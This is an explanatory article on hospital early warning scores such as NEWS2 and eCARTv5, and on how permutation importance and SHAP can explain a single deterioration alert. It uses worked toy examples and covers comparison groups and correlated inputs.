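# Explaining early warning alerts on hospital wards with permutation importance

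## Early warning alerts and the reasons shown with them

An early warning score estimates a hospital patient's risk of deterioration, meaning a worsening that may lead to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Hospitals compute it from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and sometimes from blood tests and other records. Ward staff get an alert when a patient's score, or the rise in it, passes a set threshold. Older scores are sums a nurse can do on paper. Many newer ones come from machine-learning models, which estimate risk from patterns in the records of past patients. Some of these systems show the alert with a short ranked list of the measurements that supposedly drove it. Permutation importance, which scrambles one measurement and records how the model's output or accuracy changes, is one way to produce such a list.

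Deterioration is fairly rare on ordinary wards. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) covered 362,926 stays in the Yale New Haven Health System in the United States. In 4.6% of them, the patient died on a ward or went from a ward to intensive care. Abnormal vital signs often appear between a few hours and a few days beforehand, according to *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), a review of 24 studies, so there is often time to act if someone notices them.

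### From observations to an alert

The standard score in British hospitals is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, launched it in 2012 and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2. The college's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains how to calculate the score. Staff record breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each measurement scores between 0 and 3 points, depending on how far it is outside a normal range, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more.

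Suppose a nurse observes the same patient at 10:00 and again at 14:00. The patient is invented, but the points are the real ones.

| Measurement | 10:00 | Points | 14:00 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 18 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 | 0 | 95 | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | no | 0 | yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 122 | 0 | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 96 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
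| Consciousness | alert | 0 | alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.2 | 1 | 38.3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2** | | **7** |

A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency one. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) lists what staff must do at each level. For the total of 2 at 10:00, a registered nurse assesses the patient, and staff repeat the observations at least every four to six hours. For the total of 7 at 14:00, the nurse immediately informs a doctor of at least specialist registrar level (a senior trainee), a team with critical care skills comes to assess the patient, and staff monitor the patient continuously.

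That alert needs no separate explanation because the points column explains it exactly: the score is the column's total. Breathing rate and extra oxygen account for four of the seven points. A nurse can also work out that without the 2 points for extra oxygen, the total would be 5, which still calls for an urgent review.

After an alert, the nurse may examine the patient, call for help or carry on with the existing plan. The college wants a clinician's concern to override a low score, and it asks staff to write down their reasons for not acting on a high one. Some nurses collect more information before they call. In *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, an interview study from 2026, one nurse described recording a patient's ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) because somebody would probably want it later.

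Staff also use the score differently depending on their rank. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, interviewed 16 nurses at a London hospital about NEWS. Unregistered staff often took the observations. Junior nurses relied heavily on the score, while senior nurses sometimes managed a deteriorating patient themselves instead of calling anyone. So the person interpreting an alert may be inexperienced and may not have been at the bedside when a colleague took the readings.

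### False alerts and alert fatigue

Most alerts are false, in the sense that the patient does not deteriorate soon afterwards. At Yale, Edelson and colleagues found a NEWS of 5 or more at some point in 31.8% of stays, but only 9.5% of readings that high came in the 24 hours before a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. Raising the threshold to 7 doubled that share to 19.1%, but it also missed more deteriorations. Among stays with a deterioration, the score reached 5 beforehand in 84.2% and 7 in only 67.3%.

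Some false alerts come from patients whose vital signs are always slightly abnormal. A person with a chronically fast breathing rate can set off NEWS2 repeatedly with no new decline, as Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) point out in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Staff who get many such alerts start to discount them or respond late, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Joshi and colleagues built a model to reduce false alerts, and 60% of its red alerts were correct, against 16% for NEWS2 at 7 or more. Part of that gap comes from their choice of threshold. A model score of 20 performed about as well as NEWS2 at 7, but they set the red alert at 80 to maximize precision.

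Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied how staff responded to high scores on respiratory wards in Nottingham during evenings, nights and weekends. NEWS2 was 5 or more in 24.9% of the observation sets, and 6.5% of those high scores led to an urgent medical review. (Every patient in the study had at least one recorded task for deterioration, so an ordinary ward would presumably have fewer high scores.) Reviews changed the patient's treatment 57.6% of the time. This complicates the idea of a false alert, because the Yale figures count an alert as false if the patient gets antibiotics in time and never needs intensive care, even though the alert may have worked as the hospital intended.

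### Scores that are not sums

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning score with 97 inputs. The inputs include vital signs and their trends, laboratory results, age, the time of day and nurses' records such as the Braden scale, which rates the risk of pressure sores. The model consists of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no splits on the inputs. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Software combines the trees' outputs into a probability that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care, then rescales it to a score from 0 to 100. Churpek and colleagues tested alert thresholds of 93 and 97.

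Hospitals have good reason to prefer eCARTv5 to NEWS. When a reading from the 24 hours before a deterioration is compared with one that has no deterioration ahead, eCARTv5 gives the first a higher score about 83% of the time, and NEWS about 77%. In the Yale comparison, thresholds were matched so that both scores flagged about half of the readings that preceded a deterioration. At those thresholds, eCARTv5 alerted in 20.3% of stays and NEWS in 31.8%. Both studies have authors from AgileMD, which sells eCART, but the difference is large and held at all seven Yale campuses.

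With eCARTv5, the hospital loses the points column. No table shows how much a breathing rate of 24 contributed to a score of 97, because the contribution depends on the other 96 inputs. Such models do better partly because they can learn how inputs combine. Muralitharan and colleagues list two weaknesses of scores that add up points: they leave out the trend, and they treat every vital sign on its own, although a clinician would read a fast pulse differently in a patient with a fever.

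The problem exists even with few inputs, though having dozens makes it worse. Lashen, St John and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System*, trained models in Abu Dhabi on the same seven inputs that NEWS uses. Their best model, again a collection of decision trees, predicted deterioration better than NEWS did, but they still needed a separate method, SHAP, to find out which of the seven mattered. SHAP divides one prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over all combinations of the others.

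### Explaining a model and explaining one alert

NEWS comes with two explanations that are easy to confuse. The Royal College of Physicians' table of points shows how the score works for all patients, while the filled-in chart at the end of the bed shows why a particular patient scored 7. Machine-learning models need both kinds of explanation too, and researchers produce them separately.

For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues ranked the 25 most important inputs by how much the splits on each input improved the model, averaged over all the trees. The highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours ranked first, followed by the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving, the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours and the heart rate. This ranking explains the whole model and would be the same for every ward and patient, so it can help a hospital decide whether the model makes medical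 sense, but it is nearly useless to a nurse with an alert about one person. Lashen and colleagues explained both the whole model and individual predictions. They averaged the size of each input's SHAP value over all the observation sets in their test data, which highlighted temperature and breathing rate, and they also plotted the values for the two observation sets with the highest and lowest predicted risk.

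An input can rank low in average importance over thousands of patients and still be the whole reason for one alert. In the Abu Dhabi data, about 98% of the patients' recorded consciousness readings were "alert", so consciousness adds nothing to almost every NEWS score. For a patient who has just become confused, it adds 3 points, which is enough by itself to require an urgent review under NEWS2. Permutation importance has one version for averages over many patients and another for single predictions, and a list of reasons shown beside an alert has to come from the second.

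### What "why did it fire?" can mean

Even a correct list of reasons for a single patient may not answer the nurse's question. A nurse who asks "Why did it fire?" may want to know which inputs the model used to reach this score, what has changed since somebody last reviewed the patient, what is wrong with the patient, or what to do.

For the patient with a 7, asking which inputs contributed to the score gives a different answer from asking what changed. Five measurements contributed points, with breathing rate and extra oxygen contributing the most. The whole rise from 2 to 7 came from breathing rate, oxygen saturation and the start of extra oxygen, because pulse and temperature were already worth a point each at 10:00.

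Changes in a patient's oxygen need seem to matter a good deal to the staff who decide on urgent reviews. In Nottingham, among patients on the highest level of oxygen, 16.0% of observation sets led to an urgent review when the patient's oxygen need had just risen, compared with 4.7% when it was stable. NEWS2 cannot capture most of that difference because it scores extra oxygen as yes or no, so a patient who goes from 2 to 15 litres a minute still gets 2 points for oxygen. On its web page *The National Early Warning Score*, the college warns staff about this in patients with COVID-19 and tells them to escalate any increase in oxygen, whatever the score.

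The reasons shown with an alert do not identify a diagnosis. The college's report lists pain, distress, sepsis that began outside the lungs, disorders of the nervous system and metabolic disturbances as possible causes of fast breathing, any of which could explain the patient's 24 breaths a minute. NEWS2 uses the total score, or a single extreme reading, to set how quickly somebody must come and how senior that person must be, whatever the cause. Whoever arrives decides on the treatment. In the Nottingham study, changes in treatment included giving fluid, starting antibiotics and starting diuretics, which remove fluid. Where a review changed nothing, it was because the patient was stable, a plan was already in place or the doctors had no further treatment to offer.

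A list of important inputs directly addresses the question about the model, but it is at best a clue to the other three. It can help with the question about change if the model has inputs that measure change, as eCARTv5 does. Even then it needs careful reading, because the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours can stay on a list long after the patient's breathing has settled. The time of day is also among the model's inputs, and a nurse who found it on a list would learn only about the model, not about the patient's body. If breathing rate and oxygen were at the top of a list, a doctor would have a reason to examine the chest first, but she would still not know from the list whether to give fluid or remove it.

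## How permutation importance works, for a whole model and for one alert

Permutation importance is a test of how much a finished model depends on one of its inputs. Suppose a hospital has a deterioration model and the records of several thousand past patients, including whether each of them deteriorated. To test breathing rate, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on the real records and note its average error.
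2. Shuffle the breathing rates among the patients, so that each patient gets somebody's rate at random but keeps their own pulse, temperature and everything else.
3. Run the same model on the altered records, without retraining it, and note the average error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new shuffles and average the differences.

To test how much a model relies on breathing rate, an analyst shuffles the breathing rates among the patients on the ward and measures the model's error again. The ward still has the same set of breathing rates, but they belong to the wrong patients, so they no longer help to predict who will deteriorate. If the model relied on them, its error goes up. The analyst repeats this for every other input and ranks the inputs by how much the error rose.

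As a formula, the importance of input $j$ in one shuffle is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(j)})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $x_i$ is the list of patient $i$'s inputs, and $x_i^{(j)}$ is the same list with input $j$ shuffled. $f$ is the model's predicted risk, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if not. $L$ is any measure of error, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that the results can be highly misleading when inputs are correlated, but grants that the method takes little computation, works with any model and has no settings to tune.

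### From random forests to any model

Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on each case. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases, and the cases left out of that sample are "out of bag" for that tree. Breiman shuffled the values of one input among each tree's out-of-bag cases, ran those cases through the tree and recorded its votes. He measured the input's importance as the percentage increase in wrong classifications. He needed no separate test data because each case is out of bag for some of the trees.

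Breiman, who called the approach "only a beginning", gave an example that used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a random forest that used only that issue did about as well as one that used all 16.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) defined permutation importance for any prediction model and called it "model reliance". They divide the error after scrambling an input by the original error, so a reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference and 2 means that it doubles the error. They note that subtracting the original error works too. Instead of shuffling at random, they combine each patient's breathing rate with every other patient's remaining data. This takes $n(n-1)$ predictions for $n$ patients, so for large data sets they suggest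 splitting the patients into two halves and exchanging values between them.

Shuffling the breathing rate values helps a hospital understand how much its existing model relies on them. Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining the model without breathing rate compares two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on that input. Retraining is useful if the hospital wants to stop recording breathing rate, because it would then be using the retrained model.

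Permutation importance describes one model, and an equally accurate model can give a different list of important inputs. Zou, Zou and Cai (2023), in *An efficient machine learning framework to identify important clinical features*, trained several models to recognize a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, in patients with worsening asthma. They measured the importance of 22 inputs with 100 shuffles. A neural network and a random forest were about equally good at distinguishing patients with an embolism from those without. The important inputs for the neural network were a previous embolism, long-term use of the steroid prednisone and a previous clot in a deep vein. For the random forest, they were a previous embolism and high blood fats. Only 145 of the patients had an embolism, so chance probably explains some of the difference between the lists. It would also be a mistake to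 read either list as the causes of embolisms.

### Four patients

A very small example is enough to follow every step. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs and computes

risk = 0.1 + 0.6 (if breathing is fast) + 0.2 (if there is a fever)

The hospital has records of four past patients.

| Patient | Fast breathing | Fever | Predicted risk | Deteriorated | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
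| A | yes | yes | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| B | yes | no | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| C | no | yes | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |
| D | no | no | 0.1 | no | 0.01 |

The mean squared error is 0.05 before we shuffle the breathing column. If the shuffle swaps the values of A and D, A's predicted risk falls to 0.3, D's rises to 0.7, and the mean squared error rises to 0.29. If it swaps A and B, nothing changes, because both breathe fast. The four values can be assigned to the patients in 24 ways, and each patient gets "fast" in half of them. The mean squared error averages 0.35 over all 24, so the importance of breathing is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

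A single shuffle of fever changes the mean error by up to 0.04 in either direction, but the changes cancel over all 24 shuffles. The average error stays at 0.05, so the importance of fever is 0.

Fever has an importance of zero even though the model uses it, adding 0.2 to the predicted risk of anyone with a fever. In these records, fever does not predict the outcome, since one of the two patients with a fever deteriorated and so did one of the two without. The extra 0.2 moved the prediction closer to the actual outcome for A and further from it for C. An importance of zero therefore means that the input did not make the model more accurate on these patients, though it can still change some of their scores considerably.

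The exhaustive method of Fisher and colleagues gives a larger number for breathing because it excludes the cases, possible in an ordinary shuffle, where a patient gets their own value back. The mean error after switching is then 0.45, which is 9 times the original error, a difference of 0.40. The ordinary shuffle gives a difference of 0.30, but the gap between the two methods shrinks as the number of patients grows and is negligible with thousands of records. Fever still gets a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

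### Why the whole-model list cannot explain a live alert

Suppose the hospital sends an alert whenever the risk is 0.3 or more. A, B and C all trigger one, and C's alert is false. C is breathing normally, and without the fever C's risk would have been 0.1, too low for an alert. But if the screen showed the model's permutation importance as the reasons for C's alert, the nurse would read that fast breathing was the main reason and that fever did not matter.

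Permutation importance cannot be recalculated for a live patient either, because the formula contains the outcome, $y$, and when an alert fires nobody yet knows whether the patient will deteriorate. In the embolism study, Zou and colleagues started with 3,660 patients but analysed only the 758 who had had the CT scan needed to confirm or rule out an embolism. The calculation also needs a group of patients, because it swaps values between them. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accordingly class it as a method for explaining whole models rather than single predictions.

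Real deterioration models have the same problem. *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (Jalali, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for each of three hospitals, built from about 200,000 admissions. Each model raises an alert when a patient's score first crosses a threshold. The paper used measures of importance other than permutation, and age ranked first in all three hospitals. That ranking may describe the models fairly, but a patient is the same age at 10:00 and at 14:00, so age alone cannot explain why the score crossed the threshold between those times.

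### The single-patient version

To explain one prediction, the analyst ignores the patient's actual outcome and measures how the predicted risk changes when one input changes. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) describes a family of measures that compare a model's results on real data with its results after a change to one input. Permutation importance compares the model's accuracy, while other measures in the family compare its output, which here is the predicted risk.

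The single-patient formula is

$$c_j(x) = f(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(x \text{ with input } j \text{ taken from patient } k\big)$$

where $x$ is now the patient with the alert and the sum runs over $m$ comparison patients. In words, it is the patient's actual risk minus the average risk the model would have given if this one input had come from somebody else. A positive number means that the patient's own value raised the risk. The comparison patients only supply values, so their outcomes do not matter.

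Datta, Sen and Zick give this formula for yes-or-no decisions about individuals, such as a rejected job application, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) gives the version for numerical outputs and applies it to the rating a system predicts one user will give one film. Earlier, in 2008, two research groups proposed methods that subtract an average prediction in the same way, according to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010).

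For C, the comparison patients' fever values are yes, no, yes and no. These include C's own value because Datta and colleagues draw from the whole population. With these values, C's risk would be 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which averages 0.2, so fever contributed 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. With the four breathing values, C's risk would be 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which averages 0.6, so breathing contributed 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. C's normal breathing lowered the risk, and fever is the only input that raised it. Leaving out C's own values changes the contributions to +0.13 and −0.40 but doesn't change the conclusion.

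| Patient | Risk | Contribution of breathing | Contribution of fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Breathing is the only input that matters for the whole model, but fever is the main reason for C's alert, and breathing counts against the alert. A hospital must not present a whole-model list as the reason for one alert. Even a list that describes the model correctly can name an input that was normal and leave out the one that was abnormal.

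This helps the nurse only if the screen shows the plus and minus signs. If the software sorted C's contributions by size and dropped the signs, breathing would be back at the top of the list with 0.3.

An alert either fires or doesn't, so one could also ask how often it would have disappeared if an input's value were replaced. Datta and colleagues measure this as the probability that an input is pivotal to a decision. Replacing C's fever cancels the alert half of the time, while replacing C's breathing never does, because the fever alone keeps the risk at 0.3 or above. A nurse who wants to know why the alert fired may find 50% and 0% easier to understand than +0.1 and −0.3.

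### Casewise importance in random forest software

Some software computes an importance score for each case, but this does not solve the problem of explaining one alert. The manual for a random forest package in the programming language R, *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression* by Breiman, Cutler and colleagues, calls this score "local" or casewise importance. For a yes-or-no outcome, it measures how much more often the trees misclassify a case when the software shuffles one input, counting only trees trained without that case. For a numerical outcome, it is the average increase in squared error.

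CUSO's lecture slides, *Random Forests for Regression and Classification*, give an example in which 10% of the trees misclassify a case when given its real values. Shuffling one input raises this to 11%, and shuffling a different one instead raises it to 35%, so the casewise importance of those inputs is 1 and 25 percentage points, respectively.

The slides also give an example of why importance should vary between cases. In a decision tree that uses measurements of protein and alkaline phosphate, alkaline phosphate affects the classification only when protein is at an intermediate level. Averaging importance over all cases would hide this difference.

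But casewise importance still measures error, so it needs the outcome of the case, which is known for past patients but not for one whose alert has just fired. It can also give a negative score to the input that caused a false alert. For C, the squared-error version gives breathing +0.36, because scrambling C's breathing would make a fairly low prediction much too high. It gives fever, which caused the false alert, −0.04, because scrambling the fever would on average bring the prediction closer to the true outcome. A negative score marks an input that made a prediction worse, which could be useful to a team reviewing last month's false alerts, but the score does not belong in a list headed "reasons for this alert".

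### How it compares with SHAP

SHAP is a more familiar way to explain one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced it under that name, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, describes it as often considered the "gold standard". Single-patient permutation changes one input and keeps all the others at the patient's real values. SHAP also measures the input's effect when some or all of the others are treated as unknown, in practice by replacing them with values from the comparison patients.

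Before anything is known about C, SHAP starts from the average risk of the four patients, 0.5. Learning that C's breathing is normal lowers the average to 0.2, and adding the fever raises it to 0.3, C's actual risk. Breathing therefore contributes −0.3 and fever +0.1. The contributions are the same if the fever comes first, since the average then rises from 0.5 to 0.6 before falling to 0.3. SHAP averages the contributions over the possible orders, and here the result is the same as for single-patient permutation.

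They agree because the model adds the effects of its inputs, so an input's effect doesn't depend on what else is known when it is revealed. The same would be true of NEWS, which is also a sum, but generally not of a deterioration model made of many decision trees.

The general formula, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko took from the theory of how to share the winnings of a team game, is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(p-s-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

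Here $p$ is the number of inputs, $S$ runs over every set of inputs that leaves out $j$, $s$ is the number of inputs in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. Single-patient permutation uses only the term where $S$ contains every input except $j$, and gives it full weight.

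Štrumbelj and Kononenko give an example of how that shortcut can go wrong. In logic, "1 OR 1" equals 1. Hiding either value leaves the answer unchanged, so each seems irrelevant, and nothing is left to explain the answer.

Patient A's alert has this structure. Although the risk is a sum, either fast breathing or a fever is enough to reach 0.3 and trigger the alert. If only one of A's two inputs is replaced, the other keeps the alert on. Single-patient permutation therefore gives both inputs a contribution of zero when the hospital explains the alert instead of the risk, even though A has the highest risk of the four patients. Three of the four patients trigger an alert, which leaves a quarter to explain, and SHAP gives each input an eighth. Štrumbelj and Kononenko get the same eighths for "1 OR 1".

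Interactions can also change the order of the list. Suppose a different model adds 0.6 if the patient has fast breathing or low oxygen (or both) and 0.1 for a fever, and suppose the comparison group contains every combination of the three equally often. For a patient with all three, single-patient permutation gives 0 for breathing, 0 for oxygen and +0.05 for fever. SHAP gives +0.075 each for breathing and oxygen, and +0.05 for fever. A nurse would see fever as the only reason for the alert with permutation, but as the least important of three reasons with SHAP. Most clinicians would presumably find the SHAP list more sensible.

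When inputs only matter together, single-patient permutation errs in the other direction and gives them too much credit. Suppose the risk is 0.7 for patients with both fast breathing and a fever, and 0.1 for everyone else. For patient A, who has both, the method credits each input with 0.3, a total of 0.6, although A's risk is only 0.45 above the average. SHAP credits each with 0.225, which adds up to 0.45. In general, single-patient permutation credits each input with the whole of every interaction it is part of, while SHAP divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved.

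The advantage of single-patient permutation is its simplicity. For the 97 inputs of eCARTv5, it takes 97 averages, whereas the SHAP formula involves 2<sup>97</sup> sets of inputs, a number with 30 digits. In practice, researchers don't compute them all. Štrumbelj and Kononenko sample random orders, and Jalali and colleagues used efficient software made for decision trees. So computation time is not much of a reason to avoid SHAP, at least for tree models. Instability is a more serious worry for alerts. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, which includes patients whose scores have just crossed the alert threshold.

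### Which patients to compare with

Both methods need comparison patients, and their results depend on which patients are used. Changing the comparison group changes C's contributions, even though the model, the patient and the risk of 0.3 stay the same.

| Comparison patients | Contribution of breathing | Contribution of fever |
|---|---|---|
| All four | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Those with a fever (A and C) | −0.3 | 0 |
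| Those who deteriorated (A and B) | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Only D, who has neither sign | 0 | +0.2 |

All of these rows are correct. C's fever doesn't raise C's risk above that of other patients with a fever, but it fully explains why C's risk is higher than D's.

On a real ward, permutation importance gives a common abnormality a low score. Suppose patient B, who breathes fast, is on a respiratory ward where 80% of patients do too. Compared with them, B's fast breathing contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.12. On a surgical ward where 10% of patients breathe fast, it would contribute +0.54. A nurse on the respiratory ward might conclude that breathing matters little to B's risk, even though it accounts for 0.6 of the total 0.7.

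For some models, the choice of comparison group can change the sign of an input's contribution. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that subtracts the square of its second input, and a person whose value for that input is 4. If other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, their squares average 13, so the person's 16 lowers the prediction by 3 on average. If the values are spread evenly between 2 and 8, their squares average 28, so the same 4 raises the prediction by 12.

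Some researchers compare with a single reference instead of a group. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) uses the values expected for an average healthy patient, which is close to what NEWS does. This suits vital signs, which have accepted normal ranges, but a normal value for age or time of day is less clear. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result.

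When the comparison is with a group of patients, the explanation also depends partly on chance. SHAP software usually uses a sample of comparison patients, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that different samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction. According to *RelShap* (2026), using the training records or the full data set for comparison makes a negligible difference, provided the two have similar distributions. That is reassuring about two random samples of the same patients, but it does not cover a hospital that switches from comparing against patients across the whole hospital to comparing against those on one ward.

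*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends treating the comparison group as part of the question and choosing it deliberately. A nurse who asks why this patient triggered an alert when others on the ward did not needs a comparison with those other patients. A doctor who wants to see every abnormal sign is better served by a healthy reference, and a nurse who wants to know what has changed since the morning needs the patient's own earlier readings. The alert should state which comparison the hospital chose, because "breathing rate: +0.12" means little to someone who does not know whose breathing the software used as the reference.

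## How correlated measurements distort the ranking

Many measurements taken on a ward are correlated. Systolic pressure (the peak in each heartbeat), diastolic pressure (the low point between beats) and mean arterial pressure (the average over the beat) usually all fall when a patient goes into shock. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, rises and falls with haematocrit, the share of blood volume that those cells occupy. Oxygen saturation is linked to extra oxygen because staff give oxygen to patients whose saturation is low, and the oxygen then raises it. A model may also use several versions of one measurement. For example, eCARTv5 uses the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, which can never be higher than the latest reading.

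Molnar and colleagues distinguish two problems with correlated inputs. First, the inputs share information, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them, and sharing it can make an important measurement look minor. Second, shuffling one input without the others produces combinations that never occur in real patients. The model then has to extrapolate beyond its training data, which can make a minor measurement look important.

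### Two models, one score, different reasons

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that use blood pressure and breathing rate. All inputs are standardised, meaning they are measured in standard deviations above or below the average, so −2 is very low. Systolic and mean pressure have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean they move in perfect step. Breathing rate is independent of both.

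Model A: score = −1 × systolic + 0.7 × breathing

Model B: score = −0.5 × systolic − 0.5 × mean + 0.7 × breathing

The minus signs mean that low pressure raises the score. The models are almost interchangeable, since their scores have a correlation of 0.98 across all patients.

For example, a patient might have a standardised systolic pressure of −2, mean pressure of −2 and breathing rate of +1.5. Standardised inputs average 0, so with single-patient permutation each input's contribution is its weight times the patient's value.

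| | Systolic | Mean | Breathing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 0 | 1.05 | 3.05 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 3.05 |

Both models give this patient 3.05. Model A ranks systolic pressure first, with almost twice the contribution of breathing, while Model B ranks breathing first. A nurse using Model B's list might start with the lungs when the patient's bigger problem is low blood pressure.

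Both lists describe their models correctly, but B's list has separate entries for two readings of nearly the same thing, so each gets half the credit. If a third model also used diastolic pressure and gave each of the three readings a third of the weight, each would get 0.67 for a patient at −2 on all three. Each reading falls further down the list as a model uses more versions of blood pressure.

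The effect is larger for the whole model, where one way to measure an input's importance is the mean squared change in the score when the analyst shuffles that input. The squared difference between two random patients' standardised values averages 2, so the importance is 2 × weight². In model A, systolic pressure gets 2.00 and mean pressure gets 0. In model B, each pressure gets 0.50. Breathing gets 0.98 in both models. Halving a weight cuts the importance to a quarter, so the two pressures in B add up to 1.00, half of what systolic pressure gets in A.

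For linear models, this measure is the same as ordinary permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch prove that if least squares sets the weights (it picks the ones with the smallest squared error), the average increase in squared error on the training data is

$$2\,\hat\beta_j^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the input's weight, $x_{ij}$ is patient $i$'s value and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average value. Only the weight and the spread of the input matter. The correlation with other inputs isn't in the formula, although it affects which weights the training produces.

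### Why retraining can change the top reason

A hospital may get model A or model B partly by luck. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain how this happens in models like eCARTv5, which build their trees one after another. If the first tree splits on systolic pressure, it removes most of the error that mean pressure could also have removed, so later trees gain less from using mean pressure. The theory predicts that the favoured input ends up with $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations, the ratio was about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three splits deep, so the formula is only a rough guide.

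The lasso, a linear method that pushes weights towards zero, tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest, as in model A. The trees in a random forest train independently, so they differ in which of the correlated inputs they use most. Averaging the trees evens out these differences, and the result looks more like model B.

Caraker and colleagues prove that this prevents any ranking from being faithful (it orders the inputs as the model does), stable (it is the same for every model that the training could have produced) and complete (it ranks one of any two inputs above the other) all at once. One training run might produce a model that relies more on systolic pressure, and another a model that relies more on mean pressure. A faithful and complete ranking would have to put a different pressure first for each model, so it couldn't be stable.

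The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but the same researchers surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. In a well-known set of breast cancer records, one pair of inputs swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, close to the 50% expected if their order were random.

Instability is less of a problem when one input really has a stronger effect. At a correlation of 0.5, the swapping stopped once the true weights differed by 0.2. At 0.9, in one simulation swaps still occurred in 40% of comparisons with a difference of 0.5, but in another there were none at differences of 0.2 or more. These conflicting results make it hard to say how much the effects of two blood pressure readings would have to differ to prevent swaps.

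They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the importances and ranking inputs as tied when they can't be separated. They report that this reduces swaps to below 1%. The average describes what the training tends to produce, but the hospital would use only one of the models for its alerts, and the average may not describe that model. For the patient above, averaging the lists of A and B gives 1.5 for systolic pressure, 0.5 for mean pressure and 1.05 for breathing, but neither model reached 3.05 that way.

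### Patients who could not exist

Suppose a patient in shock has a systolic pressure of 80 and a mean pressure of 58. If an analyst shuffles the mean pressures, this patient may get a value of 95 from somebody with normal blood pressure. That combination is impossible, because the average pressure over a heartbeat can't be higher than the systolic pressure, which is its peak. The model wasn't trained on such cases, but it still returns a risk, which is used to calculate the importance of mean pressure.

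Shuffling often pairs pressures that rarely occur together in real patients. In the standardised example, the gap between the two pressures is normally small. If the readings follow bell curves, about one real patient in 370 has a gap larger than three times the gap's usual standard deviation. After shuffling, about a third of the patients have a gap that large.

Models A and B handle these patients well because they compute the same weighted sum for any input, but more flexible models may not. Hooker and Mentch tested this on artificial data so they would know the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and averaged the results of 50 repetitions.

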